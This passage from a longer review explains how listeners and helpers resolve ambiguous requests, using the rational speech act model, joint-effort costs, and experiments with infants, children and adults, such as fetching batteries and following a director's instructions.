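Dale and Reiter's test applies to one noun phrase at a time. In Stone's example above, "Take the rabbit out of the hat", both noun phrases fail the test, but the verb supplies the information they lack.

If there were three rabbits and two hats, the nouns alone would leave six possible pairs, and the verb would rule out all but the one in which the rabbit is already in the hat. If each phrase had to identify its object on its own, the speaker would have to say "the rabbit that's in a hat" and "the hat that holds a rabbit". Stone calls the shorter version a case of *overloading*, in which words chosen for one purpose also serve another. Here, the listener uses the same words to work out what to do and which objects to do it to.

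Overloading can determine how an action is done as well as its target. Stone discusses an instruction from a children's craft book, "Cut the square in half to create two triangles." Halving the square with a cut parallel to one side would make two rectangles. Only a cut along a diagonal serves the stated purpose, so the author doesn't need to mention diagonals. A program that took "cut the square in half" as the whole goal would have many more satisfiers, and might well choose the wrong one.

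### From a literal listener to a pragmatic one

In the rabbit example, the words and the scene leave only one possibility. More often they leave several, and the helper has to judge which is most likely. The *rational speech act model* turns Grice's reasoning into a calculation of how likely each possibility is. Frank and Goodman introduced the model in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), and Degen sets it out in three steps in *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (2023).

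Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table. The speaker wants one of them and can say only one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

The first step describes a *literal listener*, who uses only whether each object fits the word. He rules out the objects that don't fit and treats the others as equally likely. If |w| is the number of objects that word w fits, the probability he gives to object o is

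L₀(o | w) = 1/|w| if w fits o, and 0 otherwise

On hearing "blue", he gives the blue square and the blue circle 1/2 each. On hearing "circle", he gives the blue circle 1.

The second step describes a speaker who wants this listener to pick the right object but would rather not spend much effort on words. The usefulness of a word to her is

U(w, o) = ln L₀(o | w) − cost(w)

and the probability that she says it is

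S(w | o) ∝ exp(α × U(w, o))

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results for each object still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The number α is her *rationality*, or how reliably she chooses the most useful word. When α is 0, she chooses at random among the words that fit, and as α grows, she comes closer to choosing the most useful one every time.

With α at 1 and no word costs, the exponential cancels the logarithm, and the speaker uses each word in proportion to the literal listener's chance of picking the right object. For the blue circle, that chance is 1/2 with "blue" and 1 with "circle", so she says "circle" twice as often. For the blue square, the chance is 1/2 with either "blue" or "square", so she uses them equally often.

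| Object she wants | "blue" | "square" | "circle" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Green square | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The third step describes a *pragmatic listener*, who reasons backwards from the word to the object:

L₁(o | w) ∝ S(w | o) × P(o)

P(o) is the prior probability, before the speaker says anything, that she wants object o. If all three priors are equal, the listener who hears "blue" compares 1/2 for the blue square with 1/3 for the blue circle. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.6 and 0.4. The square is more likely because a speaker who wanted the circle had an unambiguous word for it and would probably have used it.

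Degen points out that the older accounts treated an implicature as either arising or not, while this model makes it a matter of degree. The degree depends on how carefully the speaker chooses her words. Raising α from 1 to 2 increases the probability of the square from 0.6 to about 0.71, and raising it to 5 increases the probability to about 0.94.

Word costs can weaken or remove the inference. Suppose "circle" costs the speaker 0.69 more than the other words, perhaps because she is speaking a foreign language and has trouble remembering the word. She would then say "blue" half the time when she wanted the circle, just as she does for the square, so the listener could no longer tell from "blue" which of the two was more likely. In an example from Cohn-Gordon and colleagues, there is a red dress and a blue hat, and every word costs 1. Both "dress" and "red dress" identify the dress, so they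 differ only in cost, and the speaker chooses the shorter phrase with probability 0.73. The listener would therefore learn very little from her failure to mention red.

The same calculation works for quantities. In Degen's example, there are four cookies and a speaker says that Alex ate "some" of them. A literal listener gives each number from one to four a probability of 1/4. But a speaker who knew that Alex had eaten all four would say "all" with probability 0.8, so a pragmatic listener who hears "some" puts the chance of four at about 6%. If the speaker could also have said "one", meaning exactly one, the chances of one and of four are both about 8%. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, a user asked a model for "some" gold rings. A single ring was the cheapest satisfier and, on this reasoning, one of the least likely amounts for the user to have wanted.

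### When the less likely object is nearer

If the blue circle is 3 steps from the helper and the blue square is 5 steps away, the circle is the cheapest satisfier of "blue", so an effort-saving helper brings it. But the pragmatic listener calculated above that the speaker wants the square with probability 0.6. Under these assumptions, the effort-saving helper would be right 40% of the time, which is worse than choosing between the two blue objects by coin toss.

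For the circle to be the better guess, the helper needs other evidence in its favour, and the model shows how much. The circle wins if

P(circle) × 1/3 > P(square) × 1/2

so the prior has to favour the circle by more than 3 to 2. If the speaker has asked for the circle six times for every four times she has asked for the square, the two considerations cancel out exactly. If the ratio is 7 to 3, the helper should expect the circle, with a probability of about 0.61, even though she could have named it more clearly. When α is 2, the prior has to favour the circle by more than 5 to 2, because a more careful speaker would have been less likely to leave the ambiguity.

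This calculation doesn't use the distances. They would matter if they changed the prior, for example because people tend to ask for things the helper can easily reach, but that inference would rest on the effort of acting, not on the word.

The calculation also helps only if the speaker could have described some candidates more easily than others. If folders A and B look the same and neither has an obvious location or label, the speaker is equally likely to call either one "the blue folder", and the pragmatic listener can't identify the intended folder any better than the literal one.

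### When the shorter route is the right one

A pragmatic listener sometimes favours the candidate that takes less effort. *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions* (Fried, Andreas and Klein, 2017) gives an example in which a program follows written directions through a virtual building. The direction was to walk along the blue carpet and pass two objects. Both a long route ending at a sofa and a shorter route fitted this description. An ordinary instruction-following model wrongly took the long route. A model that also reasoned about the speaker stopped earlier, because someone who wanted it to reach the sofa could have said "go to the sofa".

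Here the easier action was also the intended one, unlike in the example with the circle and the square. In both cases, the listener discounts the candidate that the speaker could have described better, which may be the near one or the far one depending on the scene.

The researchers couldn't list every sentence a speaker might have used, as one can with four words, so they approximated. They trained listener neural networks to turn directions into actions, and speaker networks to turn actions into directions. The listener networks proposed up to 40 action sequences for each instruction. For each sequence, the speaker networks estimated how likely they would be to produce that instruction, and the system chose the sequence with the best combined score.

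This raised the share of routes that ended in the right place from 24.8% to 34.1% on directions several sentences long, and from 68.4% to 71.6% on single sentences. In three other tasks, which involved moving or mixing objects, the gains were 2.3, 1.8 and 0 points. To check whether the improvement came merely from using more networks, the researchers compared ten listener and ten speaker networks with twenty listener networks, and the mixed group still did better. These networks are small by present standards, and their scores are now of historical interest. But the comparison suggests that people's directions contained information about the intended route that a model trained only to follow them had missed.

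Fried and colleagues also reversed the procedure, so that the system chose directions by estimating what a listener would do with them. This helped people much more than the first version had helped the program. In a task about mixing coloured liquids in beakers, people correctly followed 29.3% of the basic system's directions and 75.3% of those chosen by estimating the listener's response. In a task with geometric shapes, people correctly followed 88% of the directions chosen this way, compared with 66% of directions written by people.

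### Testing the model on people

To test whether people reason as the model predicts, Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people online and showed each one a single picture of three objects. The objects could differ in colour, shape and texture, and the researchers varied how many shared the target's features. Each participant split a 100-point bet among the possible answers.

Three groups each covered one part of the calculation. A group of 206 saw an object and bet on which word a speaker would use for it, which tested the model of the speaker. A second group of 276 learned that a speaker had used a word they didn't know, and bet on which object the speaker meant. Since the word gave them no information, their bets measured the prior, or how much each object stood out. The remaining 263 people heard a real word, such as "blue", and bet on the object.

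The speakers' bets matched the model closely, with a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The listeners' bets correlated only weakly with the prior alone, at 0.19, but the correlation rose to 0.99 when the researchers multiplied the prior by the speaker probabilities, as the third step requires. It fell to 0.87 when they removed the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100, most of which are settled by the literal meaning.

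These numbers made the model very influential. But Frank and Goodman didn't compare it with a listener who combined the prior with the literal meaning and ignored the speaker's alternatives. Such a listener would also be right whenever a word fitted only one object.

### A simpler listener does about as well

Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, made that comparison. They first re-examined the original pictures. In about a third of them, the word fitted only one object, and in about 40%, reasoning could not have resolved the ambiguity. Only about 17% were like the blue square case, where thinking about the speaker's alternatives points to one object.

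Their first experiment had 3,374 participants and used pictures of boots, mitts, fish and tables instead of plain shapes. The simpler model predicted listeners' choices slightly better (a correlation of 0.89) than the rational speech act model did (0.87). Pictures such as a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot gave a more telling result. The blue boot corresponds to the blue square, so a pragmatic listener who hears "blue" should prefer it to the mitt, but 49% of listeners chose the boot and 51% chose the mitt.

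The speakers, however, did choose their words carefully. When the target was the blue mitt, 94% named its shape and only 6% said "blue", whereas the model with α at 1 predicts that a third would say "blue". When the target was the blue boot, 32% said "blue". If both objects are equally likely beforehand, the probability that someone who says "blue" wants the boot is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.06), or about 84%, but the listeners as a group didn't use this information.

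In some pictures, listeners' choices went strongly against the model's reasoning about the speaker. When shown two identical blue boots and one blue mitt, 79% of listeners who heard "blue" chose the mitt, though they should have leaned towards a boot because "mitt" would have identified the mitt. The mitt was the odd one out, and 69% of another group chose it after hearing only something incomprehensible. The full model still predicted these choices well because its prior was strong enough to override its reasoning about the speaker.

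The second and third experiments had more mixed results. In the second, which had 1,440 participants, 64% of those who heard "blue" chose the boot over the mitt, as the model predicts. But when the word was "boot", only 45% chose the blue boot over the green one, although the same reasoning applies. In the third, the researchers tried to make participants care about the answer by telling them that a villain had planted a bomb and they had to help disarm it. Participants found this version more engaging, but the results did not improve. With "blue", 61% chose the boot, and with "boot", only 37% chose the blue one.

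*Comparing Models of Associative Meaning* (2018) had already found something similar in games where players communicate through word associations. The researchers looked for arrangements where a literal model and a pragmatic model would disagree strongly, and the literal model predicted players' choices much better. They suggested that repeated reasoning about the other player magnifies differences between words that are too small for people to notice.

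### What one attempt can show

The participants in these online picture games saw one picture and made one choice, usually in a few seconds. That may be a poor test of whether people *can* reason about a speaker's alternatives. Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2025), in *An ACT-R model of resource-rational performance in a pragmatic reference game*, argue that people start with the simplest way of interpreting a message and try more difficult ones only when it keeps failing. On this view, Sikos and colleagues measured how people begin, and people would show the ability only with practice. In several longer experiments, listeners did make the inference more often as they saw more examples.

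Duff and colleagues also point out that some inferences of this kind are easier than others. Suppose the speaker must choose from a fixed set of messages that doesn't include "square". She can send only "red" for a red square, but either "red" or "triangle" for a red triangle. Even a speaker who chose at random among true messages would send "red" twice as often for the square as for the triangle, so the listener can pick the square without assuming that she is trying to be clear. In an experiment by Michael Franke and Judith Degen, people chose the right object in 77% of these simple cases. In harder cases, where both objects have two possible messages and the listener has to assume that the speaker prefers the clearer one, the figure fell to 57%. The blue square is one of the harder cases.

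This explanation accounts for the low scores without rejecting Grice's idea that people can reason about a cooperative speaker. It doesn't support the original claim that the model captures what listeners do on a first attempt. It also doesn't fully explain why "blue" worked better than "boot" in two of the three experiments by Sikos and colleagues, since the two words require the same number of steps.

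Franke and Degen also found that a single strategy described the speakers well, while the listeners fell into at least three groups. Some made both kinds of inference, some made only the easy kind, and some seemed to go by the literal meaning alone. A helper therefore has good reason to consider what else the speaker could have said, because speakers choose their words in a fairly regular way. The speaker has less reason to assume that her helper will consider the alternatives. If she wants the farther of two blue folders, it is safer to use a few more words to describe it.

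## What the cost of acting reveals

The speaker's decision to ask for help, like her words, gives the helper evidence about which folder she means. She could have fetched the folder herself, and asking someone else makes more sense for some folders than for others.

Effort can therefore affect the helper's decision in two ways. The helper can choose the folder that takes the least effort to fetch, as in the cheapest-satisfier rule. Or the helper can treat effort as evidence of what the speaker meant, by considering which folder she would have wanted someone else to fetch. This evidence depends on how much effort each folder would take the speaker as well as the helper, and it can favour the folder that is more trouble for the helper.

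### The folder she wouldn't ask for

Suppose the speaker is 1 step from A and 7 steps from B. The helper is still 3 steps from A and 5 from B.

| Folder | Steps if the speaker goes | Steps if the helper goes | Steps saved by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 2 |

She could pick up A herself in 1 step, and sending the helper for it would triple the walking. Sending the helper for B would save the two of them 2 steps. Only B is worth asking for, so her request suggests that she means B, although A is still the helper's cheapest satisfier.

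The combined effort also includes talking. If explaining what she wanted took as much effort as 3 steps, asking for B would no longer save any effort, and she would do better to fetch it herself.

Now suppose she is carrying a stack of boxes and can't pick up either folder. She needs help whichever one she wants, so her request is no longer evidence that she wants B. The helper has to rely on her words and on what she usually asks for.

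People don't always take the more efficient option, so the evidence is a matter of degree. If s(x) is the number of steps saved by asking for x, the chance that a speaker who wants x asks for it, and doesn't fetch it herself, can be written as

P(ask | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × s(x)))

where α is again her rationality, here meaning how reliably she takes the cheaper option. With α at 1, she would ask for A about 12% of the time when she wanted it, and for B about 88% of the time. A helper who had thought the two equally likely should now give B a probability of 0.88. For A to be the better guess, the helper would need to have thought it more than 7.4 times as likely as B before she spoke. When her hands are full, she asks for either folder nearly every time, and the probability of B goes back to one half.

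### Whose steps count

This inference assumes that the speaker cares how far the helper walks. If she counted only her own effort, and a request took less effort than a single step, she would ask for A as readily as for B. Let w be the weight she gives to one of the helper's steps compared with one of her own. Leaving out the effort of talking, a folder is worth asking for when

speaker's steps > w × helper's steps

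She asks for A only if 1 > 3w, which means w is below 1/3, and for B if 7 > 5w, which means w is below 1.4. Her request therefore singles out B only when w is between 1/3 and 1.4. A considerate colleague's w is probably well inside that range. Someone who doesn't care how many steps a robot takes has a w below it, so we could infer much less from the same request to a robot about which folder she wants.

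Experiments on people acting together suggest that they give considerable weight to a partner's effort. Török, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2019), in *Rationality in Joint Action*, had people drag a ball across a touchscreen and pass it to a partner through one of two gaps in a wall. In some layouts, the gap nearer to the first player made the whole route longer. Participants generally chose the route with the shortest total length, rather than consistently minimizing their own part or their partner's.

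A later experiment estimated the weights. Török, Stanciu and colleagues (2021), in *Computing Joint Action Costs*, seated 120 people in pairs on either side of a large touchscreen. The first player dragged either a circle or a square back to a starting point, and the partner then had to fetch the matching shape from the other side. If the square's path was a₁ long for the first player and a₂ for the partner, and the circle's paths were b₁ and b₂, the difference in joint cost was

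(a₁ + a₂) − (b₁ + b₂)

First players chose the shape with the lower joint cost 77% of the time, against a chance level of 66%. An extra centimetre on their own path lowered the odds of choosing a shape by about 31%, and one on the partner's path by about 25%. The data were compatible with equal weights, but taken at face value, the two estimates put w at about 0.8, within the range where a request singles out folder B. Players showed little interest in dividing the work evenly, making the more equal choice only 47.5% of the time.

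Those players were equals with a shared task, and neither gave the other instructions. A manager may weigh an assistant's steps differently from their own. Török and colleagues expected equal weights only where neither person outranked the other.

Steps are also only part of what an action costs. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, treat two people acting together as one "we-agent", whose cost for an action is

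cost = effort + discomfort

discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

Here, risk is how much the action exposes the two people to each other, I is how close their relationship is, and γ controls how quickly closeness reduces the discomfort. Two people sharing a burrito can fetch a knife, which takes effort, or bite from the same end, which is easy for a couple but awkward for colleagues. In six experiments with 1,554 people, the model captured what observers concluded about a pair's wishes, surroundings and relationship.

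Discomfort can reverse the conclusion about the folders. If folder A is in a colleague's open bag, the speaker may not want to reach in, even from one step away. If the helper is that colleague's close friend, it makes sense for the speaker to ask for A, and a helper who counted only steps would wrongly bring B. When the request seems wasteful whichever folder the speaker meant, the helper has probably missed a reason the speaker would rather not get it, such as discomfort or being on the phone.

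### Infants and the far battery

Children seem to use how much effort an action would take a speaker as evidence before they can say much. Grosse, Moll and Tomasello (2010), in *21-Month-olds understand the cooperative logic of requests*, tested 48 infants, 16 in each of three conditions. An adult first showed the infant a set of objects, such as a flashlight and two identical-looking batteries, only one of which worked. This taught the infants that the choice of battery mattered.

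The infant then sat on a parent's lap, 2.3 metres from each of two tables. The adult sat behind one table. A second adult put a battery on each table and the flashlight in front of the first adult, who could easily reach the near battery but not the other one, 1.5 metres away. She wore a visor so the infant couldn't see where she was looking.

In the first condition, she picked up the flashlight with one hand, said she still needed the battery, held out her free hand and asked, "Give me the battery, please!" In the second, she made the same request while holding the flashlight in one hand and a basket in the other, so she couldn't easily take either battery. In the third, her hands were free, and she told the infant to take a battery instead of asking for help.

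The infants chose the distant object in an average of 49% of trials when the adult's hands were free, compared with 23% both when her hands were full and when she hadn't asked for anything. These conditions closely match the folder example. An adult with free hands needs help only with the distant object, while one with full hands needs help with both. When her hands were full, the infants treated her request much as they treated an invitation to choose for themselves.

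Infants choosing at random would also have brought the distant battery about half the time, so the 49% doesn't show that they reliably work out which object an adult means. The evidence that they sometimes do is the rise of 26 percentage points over the other two conditions, where infants strongly preferred the near object. Grosse and colleagues attribute this preference to effort. The two tables were equally far from the infant, but the battery had to be brought to the adult and the flashlight, so fetching the far one meant walking roughly another metre and a half. The near battery was therefore the infant's cheapest satisfier, and infants took it about three times in four when they had no reason to do otherwise.

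The researchers also checked whether parents had steered the infants towards the right table. In a sample of the recordings, infants chose the distant object more often in the hands-free condition, both when they changed direction on the way (67% vs. 30%) and when they walked straight to a table (27% vs. 0%).

### Do infants just save effort?

Infants might expect people to act efficiently, which could explain these results even if they don't understand cooperation. They could infer that an adult who wanted the near battery would have taken it, so she must want the other one. In the remaining conditions, they would choose the near battery to save themselves effort.

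Grosse and colleagues replied that this explanation requires the child to consider the adult's effort in one condition and their own in the others, with no reason for the switch. If effort alone determined the choice, the child would always take the near object. They also pointed out that adults constantly ask children for things the adults could easily reach, so children have little reason to assume that people request only what is out of reach.

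The first reply is weaker than it looks, because the child can take both the adult's effort and their own into account without an unexplained change of perspective. The adult's effort is evidence about which battery she wants, and when that evidence favours neither, the child picks the one that is easier to bring. But the child must still have some reason to bring what the adult wants when something else is easier to bring, and the obvious reason is a willingness to help. The two explanations are therefore closer than the dispute suggests.

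The second reply also counts somewhat against the cooperative explanation. If adults often ask for things within their reach, a request is only weak evidence that they want the far object. An adult playing with a toddler doesn't mind how far the child walks, and may want the child to walk, so w is close to zero or even negative. This could partly explain why the infants brought the distant battery only half the time.

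Older children apply similar reasoning to less specific requests. Jara-Ettinger, Floyd and colleagues (2019), in *Social Pragmatics*, ran four experiments with a total of 112 four- and five-year-olds. In two of them, a puppet asked, "Can you help me?" without making clear whom she was addressing. Children took her to mean the closer potential helper, unless that one couldn't help. In the other two, she asked, "Can you pass me that one?" without identifying the object, and the children's choices suggested they were weighing her effort against their own.

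A child who can use someone's costs to work out what they want may not keep those costs down when helping. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025), in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, showed 64 three-year-olds a cartoon character whose way to an apple was blocked by two rocks. The children could help by having one rock moved, which opened either a short path or a long one. They chose the short path 58.7% of the time when there was one apple and 45.3% when there was an apple behind each gap, and neither result was clearly different from guessing. With one apple, the children already knew what the character wanted and needed to consider cost only in choosing how to help, whereas the infants with the batteries had to use cost as evidence. The three-year-olds' failure doesn't contradict the infants' success, but it suggests that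 the two uses of cost don't develop together.

### Planning as one agent

In *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021) built a model in which speaker and listener both reason about joint cost. They start from an ideal case in which a single mind knows everything that either person knows and controls both of them, so the two never need to talk. Since no such mind exists, each person imagines one, using only what they both know they share. The researchers call this the "Imagined We". Signals serve to bring the two imagined versions into line.

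In the simulations, the speaker knows the goal g and the listener doesn't. Writing m for the signal, a for an action and h for a goal the pair might have, the model is:

P(m | g) ∝ exp(β × U(m, g))

U(m, g) = Σₐ P(a | m) × U(a, g)

P(a | m) = Σₕ P(h | m) × P(a | h)

P(h | m) ∝ P(m | h) × P(h)

The model is easiest to follow from the last line up. A signal first rules out the goals it doesn't fit. For each remaining goal, joint planning predicts what each partner would do, which gives the likely actions after the signal. The signal's utility is the average utility of those actions, judged by the speaker's actual goal and including the cost of every step. The speaker tends to send the signal with the highest utility, and the parameter β represents her rationality. In the rational speech act model, by contrast, a word is useful if it leads the listener to the right object, however far away that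 object is.

The researchers' simulation gave the pair 8 points for reaching the right item and took away 1 for each step by either of them. With these payoffs, a speaker who wants folder B earns 8 − 7 = 1 by walking to it, while the pair earns 8 − 5 = 3 if the helper goes. But a helper who relies on the words alone is equally likely to go to A, which would waste 3 steps. Asking is then worth

½ × 3 + ½ × (−3) = 0

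so she does better to fetch B herself. If the helper always takes its cheapest satisfier, asking is worth −3. If the helper plans as part of a pair, it sees that A is hers to fetch and goes to B, so asking is worth the full 3 points. An ambiguous request pays off only if she can expect the helper to reason in this way.

In the simulation, the two agents moved around a grid holding two to nine items, each with one of three colours and one of three shapes. The speaker could walk to an item, give up, or send one free signal naming a colour or a shape. A barrier made some items harder for the partner to reach. Stacy and colleagues analysed only the scenes in which the best plan was for the partner to go.

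With nine items, the Imagined We model earned 71.5% of the best achievable score, compared with 3.7% for a simpler word-based model and 19.4% for a simpler cost-based model. In the word-based model, the speaker took the walking into account, but the partner interpreted the signal by its wording alone. In the cost-based model, the agents worked out who should handle which items, but the speaker then picked any true signal without considering how informative it was.

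The two simpler models failed in different ways. The word-based speaker expected her partner to misunderstand, so she asked less often as the number of items grew, like the speaker who fetches B herself. With nine items, she never communicated successfully. The cost-based speaker kept sending signals, but her partner kept going to the wrong item.

Reasoning about costs also helped more than extra rounds of reasoning about the other person's reasoning. In scenes with six items, the simplest Imagined We pair earned 77.7% of the best achievable score with the barrier near the partner and 64.0% with the barrier near the speaker. The most elaborate word-based pair earned 50.0% and 44.5%. The Imagined We pair did worse with the barrier near the speaker because that layout made the partner responsible for more of the items, so costs ruled out fewer of them.

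These figures show how much the reasoning helps two agents who both use it and agree about every cost, but they don't show that people reason this way. The model's agents also share a single score, so w is fixed at 1.

### Speakers count on it when the scene is simple

Yun, Stacy and Gao tested people in a similar game in *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, presented at a workshop in 2021 and posted online in 2025. Participants always played the speaker. Each scene contained five items, and the participant could either walk to the target or name one of its features to a partner, which was really a program. Reaching the target earned 40 cents, and each step cost 5 cents. The researchers analyzed data from 21 students after excluding seven others.

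In the simpler scenes, the target's colour and shape each also fitted something else. For example, the target might be a circle, with a second circle between the two players. If the barrier stood near the partner, the second circle was harder for the partner to reach, so it became the speaker's responsibility. "Circle" then identified the target, as long as the partner considered how hard the circles were to reach.

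Participants sent the better signal 91.4% of the time with the barrier near the partner and 77.1% of the time with the barrier near themselves. They decided about 31% faster in the first case, which suggests that the effort of walking made the problem easier. A simulated speaker who expected the partner to go by the words alone did the opposite, and never sent the better signal when the barrier was near the partner. The barrier made the signal riskier because that partner, if it misunderstood "circle", would make the long walk to the wrong one.

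In harder scenes, the speaker had to consider the effort of acting while also reasoning about alternative words. The barrier's position made no clear difference to the choice of signal in these scenes (65.4% and 62.6%), but participants still decided about 15% faster when it was near the partner.

Yun and colleagues take the results from the simpler scenes as evidence that people reason about joint cost, but there is another possible explanation. The barrier made the second circle harder for the partner to reach, which moved it out of the partner's area of responsibility. A partner who went to the nearest circle would probably have found the target too, so participants may have been relying on the partner to take the cheapest satisfier.

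### Listeners differ

In 2022, Stacy and colleagues reported an experiment that set listeners' own costs against joint costs. Across its four conditions, the 27 adults chose the item with the lowest joint cost 56.7% of the time, showing no overall preference between it and the item with the lowest cost to themselves. But when the words favoured one item and the costs another, 23 of the 27 consistently followed either the words or the costs. An average close to one half can therefore come from people who each interpret requests in a consistent way.

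This contrasts with the touchscreen experiments, where people weighed both players' costs in much the same way. Those players could see every path and didn't have to guess what anyone meant. The agreement is weaker when people have to coordinate without information. In her doctoral thesis, Torok (2021) asked people to choose the same object as a remote partner, without communication or feedback. The lowest joint cost moderately influenced their choices, because only some of them recognised it as the obvious choice to agree on.

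If listeners differ in this way, speakers will learn to expect different things from them, and no fixed rule about effort can be right for every speaker. Two speakers might sit at the same desk, each 1 step from A and 7 from B. The first counts the helper's steps and asks for a folder only when that saves walking, so when she says "the blue folder" she means B. The second ignores the helper's steps and is used to helpers who bring whatever is nearest, so she says "the blue folder" when she wants A and adds "on the windowsill" when she wants B.

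A helper who always applied joint cost would fail the second speaker, and one who always took the cheapest satisfier would fail the first. If the helper doesn't know who is speaking, and each speaker is equally likely to want either folder, the probability that the request means B equals the probability that the first speaker made it. Past requests are a better guide. If she has spent the week asking for pens and cups within her own reach, she probably isn't counting the helper's steps, so her request for a folder is poor evidence that she wants the far one.

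## Saving effort in interpretation

A helper can also save effort by thinking less about what the speaker meant. If folder A is nearer but half hidden, a helper who brings folder B because it is in plain view walks farther, but he avoids looking for other folders and choosing between them.

According to one well-known theory of communication, people interpret nearly everything they hear in roughly this way, and with good reason.

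### The first interpretation that will do

In *Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber (2004) agree with Grice that a speaker's words raise expectations in the listener, but they replace his maxims with the single expectation that the words will be relevant. They define a remark as relevant to someone if it combines with what he already knows to give him conclusions worth having. It is more relevant the more such conclusions it gives him and the less effort they take to reach.

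In their example, Mary dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, and she phones a dinner host to ask what is on the menu. The host could truthfully say that they are serving meat, but "chicken" would be a more relevant answer because Mary would also learn of the danger to her. He could also say that either they are serving chicken or 72 minus 26 is not 46. Mary could draw the same conclusions from that answer, but she would have to do a subtraction first, so it is less relevant than simply saying "chicken".

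A speaker who wants to be understood has reason to make her meaning easy to grasp. The listener can therefore assume that her words are worth the effort of processing and are the most relevant ones she was able and willing to use. Wilson and Sperber derive a procedure from this, in which the listener considers interpretations in the order they come to mind, easiest first, and stops at the first one that is as relevant as he expected.

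For example, Peter asks Mary whether John has paid back the money he owed her, and she answers, "No. He forgot to go to the bank." Peter expects her to explain why John hasn't paid. Forgetting to go to the place where he keeps his money would explain it, so Peter accepts that meaning of "bank" without considering river banks.

Wilson and Sperber expect this procedure to find the intended meaning because a speaker who expects the listener to accept the first satisfactory interpretation can choose words that bring the right one to mind first. She also has a reason not to leave him with two satisfactory interpretations, since choosing between them would take extra effort. So if an interpretation comes to mind easily, that is some evidence that she meant it.

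Unlike an agent that takes the cheapest satisfier, a listener who follows this procedure doesn't stop just because something fits the words. Suppose the helper knows that the speaker is about to phone a client about this morning's contract, and folder B is labeled "old invoices". Her request would make no sense if she meant B, so he should go on to consider A, even though he noticed B first. If he expected only that the folder be blue, he would stop at B.

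The procedure fails when the speaker is unable or unwilling to make the intended meaning the easiest to reach. She may not know that the helper can see a second blue folder, or she may be too busy to think about how the room looks to him. Wilson and Sperber accept that the listener's conclusion may be false, but consider it "the best a rational hearer can do".

### A candle the speaker couldn't see

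Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, created a situation in which the easiest interpretation was wrong. Two people sat on opposite sides of an upright grid of 16 slots, some of which held everyday objects. One person, the director, told the other, the listener, which objects to move. The director was secretly working for the researchers and followed a script. Some slots were covered on the director's side, so only the listener could see what was in them. The pair swapped roles for a practice round, so the listener knew what the director's side looked like.

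In one grid, the listener could see three candles of different sizes, but a cover hid the smallest from the director. When the director asked for "the small candle", he must have meant the smaller of the two he could see. For the listener, though, the hidden candle fitted the words better. In a control version, the hidden slot held a toy monkey instead of a candle.

The first experiment had 20 listeners. When the hidden object fitted the instruction, they reached for it in 23% of trials. They corrected themselves before moving it in 6% of trials and moved it in the other 17%. None reached for the hidden object in the control version. Even listeners who chose correctly were often slower. The median time to settle on the right object was about 2.8 seconds when the hidden object fitted the instruction and 2.1 seconds when it didn't.

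In case some listeners had lost track of what the director could see, the researchers ran a second experiment with 40 listeners. They kept the covered slots in the same places throughout and had the listeners put the hidden objects there themselves. Listeners still reached for the hidden object in 20% of trials and grabbed it in 15%. Just before the instruction, they looked mainly at objects both people could see, so they seem to have been trying to keep to those. But when they heard the description, they searched the hidden slots too.

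Keysar and colleagues explain this as *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for settling on something good enough instead of searching for the best. It takes less effort for a listener to consult his own view than to work out someone else's, and the speaker can usually correct any mistake. The researchers also thought that such mistakes would be fairly rare in ordinary conversation, because speakers adapt what they say to their listeners. Their director couldn't adapt, because he followed a script in which every critical instruction fitted one object from his side and a different one from the listener's. The error rates therefore show what can happen in an unfavourable case, not how often people misunderstand each other.

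### Narrowing the candidates early

In other experiments, listeners ruled out unsuitable objects almost as soon as they heard the relevant words. In *Circumscribing Referential Domains during Real-Time Language Comprehension* (2002), Chambers, Tanenhaus and colleagues tracked people's eye movements as they followed instructions to move objects on a table. When a can was the only container among the possible destinations, people who heard "Put it inside the can" began to favour the can at about the end of "inside", before they heard "can".

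The second experiment tested whether listeners also considered what was physically possible. Its 16 participants saw a large can and a small can, among other objects, and heard "Put the cube inside the can." The cube fitted either can in some trials and only the large one in others. If listeners considered only the words, both cans would be candidates whatever the size of the cube.

With the large cube, which fit in only one can, people were reliably looking more at the correct can 300 to 400 milliseconds after the start of the word "can". With the small cube, which fit in both, this took about 100 milliseconds longer. But when the instruction was to put the cube inside "*a* can", people settled on a can sooner if both would work than if only one would. If people had simply been looking for a way to carry out the task, having only one workable can should have made them faster whether they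 heard "the" or "a". Chambers and colleagues concluded that listeners first narrow the candidates to those that would work, and then interpret "the" as referring to the only one left.

These results don't contradict those of the director task, because both people could see the cube and the cans, so the listener didn't need to consider a different point of view. *Pragmatic effects on reference resolution in a collaborative task* (Hanna and Tanenhaus, 2004) describes a cooking experiment that bears more directly on the disagreement. People helped a cook, who was working for the researchers, follow a recipe. Both could reach the objects in the cook's area, but the cook couldn't reach those in the helper's area. She asked the helper to move something, such as "the cake mix", when there was one in each area.

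If the cook's hands were free, she could have moved the nearer cake mix herself, so the request pointed to the one in the helper's area. If her hands were full, she might have meant either. The 12 helpers' eye movements matched this reasoning. They considered both areas when the cook's hands were full, and began to do so while she was still naming the object. The infants sometimes reasoned in much the same way about the batteries, but the eye movements show how quickly adults can do it.

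The experiment has weaknesses, and Faust (2014) pointed out some of them in a seminar presentation on the study. The cook wore sunglasses, but she may still have given non-verbal clues. She also began her requests with "Oh, first could you" when her hands were full, and helpers might have inferred from that phrase alone that something had changed. In other parts of the script, she started to ask for help and then said she could move the object herself. This may have led the helpers to pay more attention to her reach than they normally would.

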